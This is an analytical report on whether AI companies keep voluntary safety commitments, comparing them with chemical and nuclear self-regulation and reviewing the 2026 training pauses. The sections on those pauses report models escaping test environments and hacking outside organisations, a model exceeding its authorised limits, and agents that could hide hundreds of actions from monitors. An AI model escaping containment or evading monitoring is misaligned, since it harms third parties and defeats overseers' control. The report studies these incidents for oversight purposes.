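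These warnings are weaker evidence than they seem, since companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly so that shareholders will struggle to claim later that the company misled them. Anthropic has reserved the right to put safety first without committing to any particular sacrifice. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down the company's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. He says that Anthropic's central plan is to have its AI help build better AI, and that the company tells investors it will lose to its rivals if this plan fails.

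Control of the votes does not remove the financial pressure either. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800bn, about 23 times its revenue of $35bn in the year to September 2026. The company had about $131bn in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it could survive a long delay to one model, but it could not stop selling models for several years and still pay for that computing power.

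The founders also have a personal stake. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts Dario Amodei's holding at about 245 million shares, worth some $20bn at the listing price. Each co-founder has pledged to give away 80%, which would leave him around $4bn. A delay that cut the share price by 10% would then cost him about $400m of his own money instead of $2bn. The pledge considerably weakens the incentive to avoid delay, though a founder who cares about the charities would still mind their share of the loss.

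### Safety staff and executive pay

The engineers who test a dangerous model learn of the danger first, while the board hears about it late, if at all. The most direct safeguard would be to require the engineers' agreement before a release, but companies have mostly not done this. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence and made a recommendation, which OpenAI's leaders could accept or reject. The group could not block a release, though it could make going ahead awkward, especially since the board's safety committee oversaw the process.

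Anthropic's October 2024 policy came closer to a veto by giving the final judgement on dangerous capabilities jointly to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. That officer was Jared Kaplan, another of the company's seven co-founders. A founder can disagree with the chief executive without fearing for his job, but he also owns about as much of the company as the chief executive does. An ordinary tester with a formal right to stop a release would have much less money at stake, but she would need protection from the managers whose launch she had delayed.

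Linking executives' pay to safety would change the incentives of the people who can already say no. After hackers broke into its systems in 2023, Microsoft tied a third of the individual-performance part of senior executives' bonuses to their work on cybersecurity for the financial year starting in July 2024. The board had to judge that work, which is easier for security than for rare disasters. An AI executive could earn a full safety bonus for years because nobody had yet misused the model.

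The size of a safety bonus also matters. If delaying a release would reduce the value of an executive's shares by $400m, a $1m bonus is unlikely to persuade her to delay it. A company could tie her pay more closely to safety by holding back a large part of her shares for ten years and cancelling them after a serious failure, but she would then have more reason to hide such a failure.

### Embedded evaluators

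In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. They would have "employee-like access" to check safety practices and report incidents, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*. Anthropic committed to doing this unilaterally, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. Such evaluators could read test results before managers summarised them and ask the testers what they thought.

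Anthropic has some experience to build on. Earlier that month it announced that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would spend eight weeks investigating four incidents in which Anthropic's models had hacked into other organisations' systems. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, reported that Anthropic had left open the possibility of a longer arrangement. That investigation covers known incidents, whereas an embedded evaluator would ideally find problems before they led to incidents.

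By the time of the October prospectus, Anthropic still accepted embedded evaluators, but it would not slow its development unless the rest of the industry did too, according to Mowshowitz. This fits the two-company example in the previous section. A developer that admits an evaluator gives up some secrecy and suffers some embarrassment, while slowing down alone could lose it customers.

METR's independence is already disputed. Kevin Bass, a Substack writer, alleged that an Anthropic investor's fortune supports METR through charitable foundations. Protos had not verified his claims. METR says it takes no funding from AI companies, although they give it substantial free use of their models for testing. Even if the allegation is false, an evaluator who works at a developer's invitation has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Fixed terms would help, as would a rule that the developer cannot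 end the arrangement because of what the evaluator finds.

The pledge also gives evaluators no power to stop a release. An evaluator who discovered that the hospital filters were missing could tell the board or the public, which would make detection far more likely. But detection affects the developer's finances only if something costly follows. If customers don't react because the victims are strangers, the filters save the developer only $20m instead of $30m. Without the threat of a fine, it still has no financial reason to spend $50m on them.

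## What self-regulation achieved in older industries

Chemical makers and nuclear operators regulated themselves long before AI companies promised to, and researchers have measured some of the results. Most of the good evidence is about pollution, because American factories above a certain size have had to report their toxic emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) since 1987. They must report whether or not they belong to a voluntary programme, so researchers can compare members with non-members.

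Self-regulation in older industries produced mostly disappointing results. Several programmes had no detectable effect, and the more successful ones were usually backed by an outside auditor or a regulator.

### Why falling emissions prove little

In 1991 the EPA asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995, compared with 1988. About 1,300 companies joined this 33/50 Program. They got certificates and good publicity, and faced no penalty if they later dropped out. Releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 47% between 1991 and 1995, and the EPA said the country had reached the 50% target a year early, according to Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*

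But companies might have made the same cuts anyway. The baseline year was three years before the programme began, so companies could count reductions they had made before promising anything. Resources' *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work* points out that some of the later cuts were compulsory under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, and the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act.

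Comparing members with non-members removes part of this problem. Suppose members' emissions fall by 40% and non-members' by 30%. The programme accounts for the 10-point difference only if both groups would have followed the same trend without it, and companies that volunteer may well be unusual. This selection problem can make a programme look better or worse than it is. A company that has already ordered cleaner equipment has good reason to join for the certificate, and the programme then gets credit for cuts the equipment would have produced anyway. A very dirty company might join to repair its image. It may then improve quickly because it has cheap cuts left to make, or hardly at all because it only wanted the better image.

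Researchers have two common ways of correcting for differences between factories that join voluntary programs and those that don't. Three EPA economists, Griffiths, Wheeler and Wolverton, use matching in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs* (2016). They estimate how likely each factory was to join, based on its earlier characteristics, and compare members with non-members that were about equally likely to join. Other researchers model the decision to join and adjust the estimated effect accordingly. Neither method fully corrects for things the researchers cannot see, such as equipment a factory had on order.

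Researchers who studied the 33/50 Program in different ways came to opposite conclusions. Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, looked at the chemical industry from 1991 to 1993 and, after correcting for selection, found that joining led to a significant fall in releases. Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, looked at 19 industry groups up to 1995 and attributed the decline to an independent trend. (Madhu Khanna worked on the first study and Neha Khanna on the second.)

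Vidovic and Khanna (2011) compared 2,034 factories whose parent companies had all joined the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program. Some of the factories had also made their own commitments to the EPA, and those commitments made no detectable difference. This design avoids comparing companies that volunteer with companies that don't, but it could miss a real effect, because a company might keep its promise by cutting emissions at factories that had made no commitment. *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program* (Bi and Khanna, 2012) found that participants did cut releases significantly faster.

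More than 20 years after the programme began, researchers still disagreed about whether it had worked, even though it had a numerical target, a fixed baseline and compulsory reporting. The AI companies' 2023 commitments to the White House had none of these, so it is harder to tell whether they changed the companies' behaviour.

### A programme that expelled nobody

Responsible Care is the closest of these programmes to what AI companies have promised. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the American chemical industry's main trade body, started it in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people did not distinguish between chemical companies.

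Every member of the association had to adopt the programme's codes, which listed more than 100 management practices but set no level of emissions. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) notes that a company could have met this requirement by using less office paper. Companies graded their own progress each year. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so. The Seoul commitments on AI also leave each company to set its own thresholds and judge whether it has met them.

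King and Lenox followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted emissions of each chemical by its toxicity. They predicted each facility's emissions from its size and line of business, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction. They counted a firm as improving if its facilities' emissions fell relative to their predictions from one year to the next.

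Members of the programme improved more slowly than non-members, by about 6% of a standard deviation a year. This small gap was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. They are therefore cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, but more confident that it did not speed up improvement. Companies that joined after 1990 did not significantly change their performance after joining.

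The firms that joined were also dirtier than others of their size and type. Dirty firms generally improved faster the following year, which makes the members' slow progress look worse. King and Lenox suggest that membership helped poor performers look like everyone else. They also suggest a more innocent explanation, that members may have reported their emissions more carefully. Members would then have looked dirtier in 1990 than they were and had fewer easy cuts left to make.

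Total toxicity-weighted emissions in the industry fell by nearly half over the same period, which a trade association could have presented as a great success. But in one of King and Lenox's estimates, the annual rate of reduction rose after 1990 by about 11 percentage points for non-members and only about two for members. One possible reason is that Responsible Care drew the public's attention to the companies outside it. If so, the programme helped to reduce non-members' emissions, and comparing members with non-members understates its benefit.

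The association later tightened the programme, and by 2002 it had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Andrew King writes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with helping the programme achieve its promise. But Griffiths and colleagues cite a 2015 study that again found no greater improvement among members.

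Weak goals may be part of the trouble in other programmes too. Darnall and Sides pooled nine studies from 1999 to 2007 and got disappointing results. Darnall linked these partly to goals that were less demanding than those some non-members had set themselves (reported in Environmental Protection's *Study*, 2008).

### What an outside audit adds

ISO 14001 is an international standard for how a company manages its effect on the environment. To be certified, a factory reviews its practices, draws up a plan, makes particular people responsible for it and sets out how it will correct problems. Like Responsible Care, the standard specifies procedures and sets no emissions limit. The main difference is that outside auditors usually check the factory, which must be recertified every year. Setting up the system and having it audited cost between $25,000 and more than $100,000 per factory in the early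 2000s.

Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied 3,709 American facilities, 151 of which had joined ISO 14001, a voluntary environmental management standard, by the end of 2001. They measured how much of 2000 and 2001 each facility spent in violation of clean air rules. They controlled for its record in 1995 and 1996, mostly before the standard's launch in October 1996, and modelled its decision to join. They estimated that certification cut the time in violation by about seven percentage points, or 25 days a year.

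This is a much better result than Responsible Care's, but it depends heavily on the statistical adjustment. In the paper's simple averages, certified facilities were in violation 11.4% of the time and the rest 12.5%, a gap of about one percentage point. Those two averages can't both be right, because the paper also gives 11.4% as the average for the whole sample, 96% of which was uncertified. The adjusted effect is larger because it relies on a plausible inference that the facilities that joined would otherwise have done worse than their records suggest.

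The study also measures compliance with the law, while King and Lenox measured pollution. A factory can break fewer rules without emitting less, because many rules concern equipment and paperwork. Prakash and Potoski's later book, *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, reports that certified companies also pollute less on average.

Regulators and plant managers repeatedly told Potoski and Prakash that the outside audit discouraged companies from shirking. The two researchers think this is why ISO 14001 did better than Responsible Care, though they have no direct evidence for it. They also don't claim that the standard would work if the law behind it were weaker. The factories they studied already faced inspections and legal limits, and the standard helped them meet those limits.

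### Programmes with a regulator behind them

In 2007 Ohio invited 100 of its largest polluters to set their own targets for cutting toxic emissions. Griffiths and colleagues found that the invited factories cut their air emissions significantly whether or not they joined, so being invited seems to have mattered more than joining. They suggest that companies may have expected compulsory cuts if the voluntary ones failed, although the state did not say so in its invitation. They also cite studies of the 33/50 Program in which factories that inspectors had already visited were more likely to join and to reduce emissions.

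A threat doesn't guarantee a large effect, however. Resources summarises case studies from the United States, Europe and Japan, in which the energy and climate programmes typically cut emissions or energy use by about 5% and never by more than 10%. German cement makers, who at first faced no threat or reward, improved their fuel efficiency at about the same rate as in the previous two decades. Danish companies got a tax rebate for promising to save energy and had to repay all of it if they broke the promise. They saved between 2% and 8%. Stronger incentives led many more companies to take part but had only a small effect on how much each one did. The case studies' editors conclude that voluntary programmes are hard to recommend where a government wants major changes in behaviour.

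Nuclear power is the usual example of self-regulation that worked. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, American nuclear operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and assess their plants. King and Lenox report that Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), judged it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

The institute had several advantages over the chemical association. It had fewer companies to deal with, and government regulation limited competition between them, so an operator that spent more on safety was less likely to lose business. It also had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice gave its assessments to the commission, which could then make its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown.

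The evidence that INPO succeeded is weaker in one respect than the evidence that Responsible Care failed. Every American nuclear operator belonged to INPO, so there were no non-members to compare, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was regulating the same plants throughout. Nobody can say how safe the plants would have become without INPO. INPO is still the most relevant precedent for AI's worst dangers, because it dealt with rare disasters, while the pollution programmes dealt with emissions that a factory can measure every year.

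### Do AI companies meet the conditions?

King writes for Tuck School of Business that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and usually on third parties to check compliance. The cases above suggest that a programme also needs a way to punish or exclude members that fail, and that companies need a reason to care about each other's failures. In 2026, AI companies partly meet the condition on third-party checks and do worse on the others.

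Each company that signed the White House Accord has to hire an external auditor, and Anthropic and OpenAI have also said they will admit embedded evaluators. Responsible Care had no comparable outside checks in the 1990s. The companies choose their own auditors, but that alone need not make the audits useless, since factories seeking an ISO 14001 certificate do the same. The bigger problem is that the Accord prescribes no testing method, whereas ISO auditors work to a common standard, so one AI company could pass an audit that another would fail.

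King and Lenox argue that the people who oversee a programme must be informed as well as independent. They note that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries, because they chose one of the most closely measured industries in a country with elaborate reporting rules. AI developers largely write their own safety reports. An auditor inside the company may learn a lot, but outsiders could still struggle to tell whether the Accord's signatories were any safer than other developers.

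Nobody can expel a company from the Accord, and expulsion might do it little harm anyway. The threat of losing membership only works if membership is valuable. Ford, for instance, began requiring its suppliers to have ISO 14001 certification, so a supplier that lost its certificate could lose a customer. Hospitals and banks could do the same for AI by refusing to buy models from developers without a clean audit. Developers would find it harder to punish each other, since antitrust law often limits the penalties that competitors can agree to impose, as it did for the chemical association.

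It is harder to judge how far AI developers share the damage from one another's failures. Jennifer Nash, who has studied trade associations' environmental codes, finds that associations impose them only in industries that the public distrusts or thinks dangerous. AI developers have some reason to fear each other's accidents, since a disaster caused by one company's model could bring strict laws for all of them. But when a smaller failure drives customers away from one developer, many will go to its competitors. Nuclear operators faced much less of this kind of competition.

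Even when companies share a bad reputation, they may respond by improving their image instead of their conduct. King and Lenox contrast chemical companies with fishermen, who lose their own catch if they overfish. Pollution hurt chemical companies mainly by damaging their reputation, so their association could help its members by improving the industry's image without reducing pollution. AI developers are in much the same position when their products harm people who have no dealings with them.

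The threat of law varies by place. The European Union already has binding rules, but the US federal government responded to the events of 2026 with a voluntary Accord. A company that broke the Accord would risk little beyond an untested charge of misleading the public. Delaware's attorney general has more power over OpenAI, but only because of how the company restructured. INPO, the nuclear power industry's self-regulatory body, could take a bad assessment to a commission with the power to close the plant, whereas an AI company's auditor under the Accord reports to a committee of the company's own board.

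## How AI companies have kept their promises

No official body checks whether AI companies keep their voluntary commitments, so researchers and campaign groups have tried to do it, mostly by reading what the companies publish. This works reasonably well for promises that can be checked against public documents, such as a promise to issue a safety report, but badly for the most demanding promises, partly because a company can rewrite one before it has to keep it. Those are easier to judge from what companies did when a promise began to conflict with their interests.

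### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments. A company got one point on each of the 30 indicators if its own publications up to 31 December 2024 showed that it had met the indicator as worded. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on 76% of them. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

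Vague wording caused much of the disagreement. For example, the companies had promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams without defining the word. The researchers decided to give the point to any company that named such a team and showed that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks, and only Google and Inflection earned it.

The average score was 52%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft tied at 83%, Google scored 80%, Meta and Amazon scored 67%, and nobody else got above 53%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off, while the others had had at least 15 months. The top six were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. (The published figures don't fit together perfectly. In the abridged conference version, Wang and colleagues give the average as 54%, and the six members' individual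 scores average 77%, not the 74% stated in the longer one. These differences are too small to affect the broad picture.)

Companies did best on promises that served their own interests. All 16 published something about what their models could do. Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, since describing a model's abilities also advertises it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, because both had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute examine their models. Companies averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and eight scored zero. This surprised the researchers, because a reward scheme works better when more people know about it.

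The highest average, 92% for marking AI-generated audio and images, is inflated because many companies made no models that produce audio or images and got the points automatically. The seven companies that made such models averaged 84%.

The lowest average score was 17%, for protecting model weights, and 11 companies scored zero. This is probably due to the scoring method rather than poor security, because developers have commercial reasons to guard their weights. A company with excellent security gets no points if it doesn't disclose the details, which companies often have good reason to keep secret and had never promised to publish. Some of the 11 also develop few models of their own, so they have few weights to protect.

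The 17% figure is weak evidence of poor security and better evidence that companies disclose less than they safely could. Anthropic said it had a programme for detecting insider threats, while OpenAI and Microsoft described secure research environments with access controls. These disclosures would not help a thief much, and the companies that scored zero could probably have made similar ones.

The method can also overstate how well a company has kept its promises. Wang and colleagues did not use leaks or press reports, and they gave credit for a helpful step even if the company did something else that undermined it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child safety organisations, although encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scores also cannot separate what a company did because of its promise from what it would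 have done anyway, a problem that researchers studying the 33/50 Program faced too. The July 2023 signatories scored much higher on average than the companies that joined that September, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's existing business better.

OpenAI scored 83% because it had published adequate evidence for 25 of the 30 indicators. The researchers gave some companies less credit than the companies claimed. Meta claimed to have kept its promise on sharing information by publishing documents about its models, but the researchers had already counted those documents under public reporting. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who find security flaws but did not specify that the scheme covered its AI systems.

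### What happened to the Seoul frameworks

The main Seoul promise is easier to check because each signatory had to publish a safety framework before the summit in France in February 2025. That month the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found that most of the original 16 signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully kept the promise, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025).

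Four more companies signed after the summit in Seoul, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 published frameworks in December 2025. The other eight signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had not published one, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). This is a poor result for an easy promise, since a company can write a framework in a few months without delaying a product.

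Twelve companies published safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the commitments in them against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%.

These scores are low, but the standard is demanding because aviation has had decades to develop its methods. Stelling and colleagues therefore also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best practice of any of its peers on every criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median, which suggests that a typical company could have promised far more using only practices its peers had already adopted.

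The gap was widest on governance, where the median company scored 20% and a company that adopted the best existing practices would have scored 75%. Most companies did not describe an executive responsible for risk, and seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. All 12 scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. They tended to use words like "severe" and "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms, and most used phrases like "may consider" about drastic steps such as pausing development.

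Stelling and colleagues scored only what companies had written down, so a company's score could be better or worse than its conduct deserved. But vague wording also makes it much harder to check conduct later. If a company writes that it "may consider" a pause, it keeps its commitment whether or not it pauses.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies, and seven outside experts graded them. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, and Meta got a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Since the previous winter, OpenAI had fallen from a C+ and Meta had risen from a D.

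The experts relied on judgement much more than Wang and colleagues did, and could weight each indicator as they liked. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several prominent members of the panel share its concerns. Mistral complained that the approach penalises companies that release their models' weights, whose customers can add whatever safety controls they need. A panel with different views might have given noticeably different grades.

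Some of the specific findings are harder to dismiss. Z.ai, which signed the Seoul commitments as Zhipu.ai, had still not published a framework. It was unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. The institute found no procedure at xAI linking a breached threshold to the decision to release a model, although that link is the central idea of the commitments xAI had signed in Seoul.

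The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a dangerous threshold. A compliance score can easily miss such changes, because a company can't break a promise it has already dropped. Finding out whether companies keep promises that turn out to be against their interests requires looking at individual cases.

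### Promises that became expensive

In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team that would work over four years on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as intended. This was a large sacrifice at the time, because OpenAI could not use the team's chips to train or run products. But the amount was fixed, so if OpenAI's total computing power grew fivefold, the team's share would fall to 4%.

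In May 2024 Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to the promised 20% of computing power, and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. Fortune cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team. OpenAI broke up the team that month, less than a year into the four years the pledge covered. It said it was integrating the work more deeply across its research, which does not explain the shortfall. The break-up makes it hard to believe that OpenAI intended to supply most of the computing power later, although the pledge did not include a schedule and so allowed for that.

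Google's lapse was smaller. It had promised the White House a safety report with each significant new model, but it released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without one. It published a six-page document about three weeks later. Google said the March version was an experimental release. By that reasoning the report was early, since Google did not declare the model generally available until June. But people were already using the model in March, so they were exposed to any danger the report might have warned of, whatever Google called the release. The delay also helped Google commercially, because it could offer customers its best model without waiting for the report.

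In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would still keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

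On 24 February 2026, Anthropic changed its policy of pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Under the new version, Semafor reported that month, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. In place of the earlier pledge, it promised to publish safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

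Both changes have a serious argument behind them. Suppose that in the hospital example a rival already sells a model that helps hackers just as well. Attackers can use that model instead, so the developer's filters might cut the probability of an attack by only one percentage point rather than five. The public then gains $20m from filters that cost $50m, so fitting them is no longer worthwhile for anyone.

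But the rival can make the same argument. Each company's filters look pointless as long as the other has none, but if both fitted them and neither lost customers to the other, they would spend $20m each and prevent $100m of harm between them. When a promise depends on competitors' behaviour, each company can use the others' inaction as an excuse for its own. Stelling and colleagues similarly worry that frameworks that measure risk relative to other developers could let standards fall across the industry.

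A conditional promise can still be better than an unconditional one that nobody believes. If Anthropic would never have stopped for a year while OpenAI and Google overtook it, then it told the public the truth when it said so in February 2026. But in that case, governments and recruits may have relied for more than two years on a pledge the company would not have kept. The exception also applies in just the situation the pledge was for, when close competitors make pausing harder and put a developer under the most pressure to cut corners.

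Companies have since said they would support a joint pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option within days of each other in 2026 and that Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause too. All three want several well-resourced companies, in countries including the United States and China, to stop at the same time under terms that everyone can verify. None has offered to pause first, and the proposals don't define what would trigger a pause or who would decide when to end it.

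### The pauses of 2026

The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so its grades do not reflect what happened that summer. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, along with four services that OpenAI did not name. Over the next three months, OpenAI held back more of its work than any of its promises had clearly required.

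OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI said it was also holding back its largest planned run until it had more evidence that its safeguards worked. According to a later post, *Path to Astra*, it restarted that run on 28 August.

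OpenAI began a second pause on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. This time the company stopped training its most capable models and largely stopped using them internally. On 28 September Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

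| What OpenAI held back | When it resumed |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | After two weeks, by 18 August |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | 28 August |
| Training and internal use of its most capable models | 1 October, after 11 days |
| The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The restart on 1 October covered training and internal use, not this release |

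Anthropic also held back some of its work. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, which was much the same problem OpenAI had.

OpenAI said that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", though it did not publish a figure. It estimated that monitoring its models now used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. This is separate from the 20% it had promised the alignment team in 2023, and it covers only part of the company's work, but it shows that OpenAI could divert a lot of computing power to safety once it considered the need urgent.

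In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI committed to applying safeguards during development as well as at release to any model that reached the "Critical" level of dangerous capability. On 7 August the company determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached that level in cybersecurity. It then required its strictest controls for work on Astra and kept many tasks paused until they met the new standard. OpenAI appears to have followed its framework, at least in part, when doing so was inconvenient.

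At the same time, OpenAI began to rewrite the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Critics of the Seoul commitments would fear a company changing its rules just as a model reaches the top threshold. OpenAI described the rewrite as an extension, covering risks in training that the old version had largely missed, and it had already added stricter controls. Those controls don't show whether the new thresholds will also be stricter.

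### Commitment, or a reaction to events?

OpenAI's August pause and Anthropic's pause both followed embarrassing break-ins, and by then the companies had much stronger selfish reasons to be careful. The victims of the July attack were identifiable businesses that could complain, sue or talk to the press, and the attack also gave OpenAI's customers a reason to worry. In the earlier inequality, both the share the company bears, s, and its loss of reputation and business, R, had probably risen sharply. Eleven days without training may well cost a company less than a second such attack.

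AI developers also faced a legal threat. When Anthropic released a model called Fable 5 in June, the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension within days, citing national security, according to the Future of Life Institute. Similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model. American developers then knew that the government could take a product off the market. OpenAI did not mention this risk in its August statement, and there is no direct evidence that it paused for legal reasons, but its managers had good reason to consider the risk.

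The shelved release is better evidence of restraint than the pauses in training. During a training pause, a company still earns money from the models it already sells, and it can make up some of the lost time later. When it shelves a finished model, it loses sales to competitors with something new to offer. OpenAI also acted on an internal test result, before the public had seen that model do any harm. The decision comes close to counting against the claim that companies neglect harms when prevention is expensive.

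It falls short in two ways. OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra, which had gone on sale that month, so it lost only the extra revenue from an improved version. And an agent that exceeds its authority endangers the customer who runs it as well as strangers, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to fix the problem. It would not have had that reason if the model were perfectly obedient but good at helping criminals.

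Before the summer, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. Most of the people it was protecting were not its customers. The decision may have helped it recruit staff and win customers elsewhere, but a company that cared only about revenue would have found it easier to agree to the demand.

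Even this promise proved hard to monitor. The Future of Life Institute reports that an interviewer pressed Dario Amodei on Anthropic's possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. Amodei conceded that he did not know how the military had used the company's system, but maintained that the use did not cross Anthropic's red lines because a human had made the final decision. A developer can refuse a contract, but once a customer has the model, the developer may not get the information it needs to keep a promise about how the model is used.

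The events of 2026 also complicate the argument that competition prevents any company from stopping alone. OpenAI and Anthropic had both written exceptions for competition into their policies, yet both paused part of their work without waiting for anyone else to agree. Companies can apparently pause for a few weeks even in a close race. That doesn't mean either company would accept a six-month pause, which is closer to what the original pledges might have required if a dangerous model lacked adequate safeguards.

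OpenAI did not need anyone outside the company to approve the end of its pauses. Before the October restart, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped their restricted environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed what they had found and said it knew of no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

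Outside evaluators found further problems. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot project earlier in the year. On 22 October they reported that agents could have used one weakness to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two organisations it had since patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards. The organisations had not verified the fixes, and by then training had been running again for three weeks.

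## What research finds about employees who report wrongdoing

Outside evaluators such as METR see inside an AI company only when it invites them, and for a few weeks at a time. Its employees are there all year and come across problems in their ordinary work. Critics of self-regulation claim that managers often disregard what these employees tell them. Most research on how managers respond to such reports concerns fraud, theft and harassment, which are common enough for researchers to count.

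For a warning to work, someone has to notice the danger and decide to speak, someone else has to listen, and a person with authority has to act. The reporter also has to learn the result, or she may not speak up next time.

### Noticing

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 came to light, using about 800 news articles on each. Management or the board revealed 64. Employees exposed 26 of the other 152, or 17%, more than any other group. Auditors exposed 16, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial markets regulator, exposed 10. One reason employees exposed the most is that they come across evidence in their work, while investors have to look for it.

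But 17% is also low, because few frauds can happen without several employees knowing. Some of those employees may have secretly tipped off a journalist, and the researchers would then have credited the journalist. Even so, most people who knew about a fraud seem not to have exposed it.

A danger that grows slowly is harder to notice than a forged invoice. The sociologist Diane Vaughan showed how this can happen in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. In 1981 engineers found that hot gas had eroded one of the rubber rings sealing the joints of a shuttle's booster rockets, which the design did not allow for. They decided after studying the damage that there was still enough margin, and kept flying. More damage followed on later flights, and each safe return seemed to confirm their analysis.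 Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" to describe how the engineers came to compare new damage with what they had already accepted instead of with the original design.

Unlike the DuPont executives, who knew about the pollution and could profit by continuing it, NASA's managers in Vaughan's account believed the risk was acceptable because their estimate of it had gradually shifted. They did not knowingly sacrifice lives to meet a schedule. The remedy may therefore need to differ, since a heavier penalty does little to deter a manager who sincerely thinks the accident won't happen.

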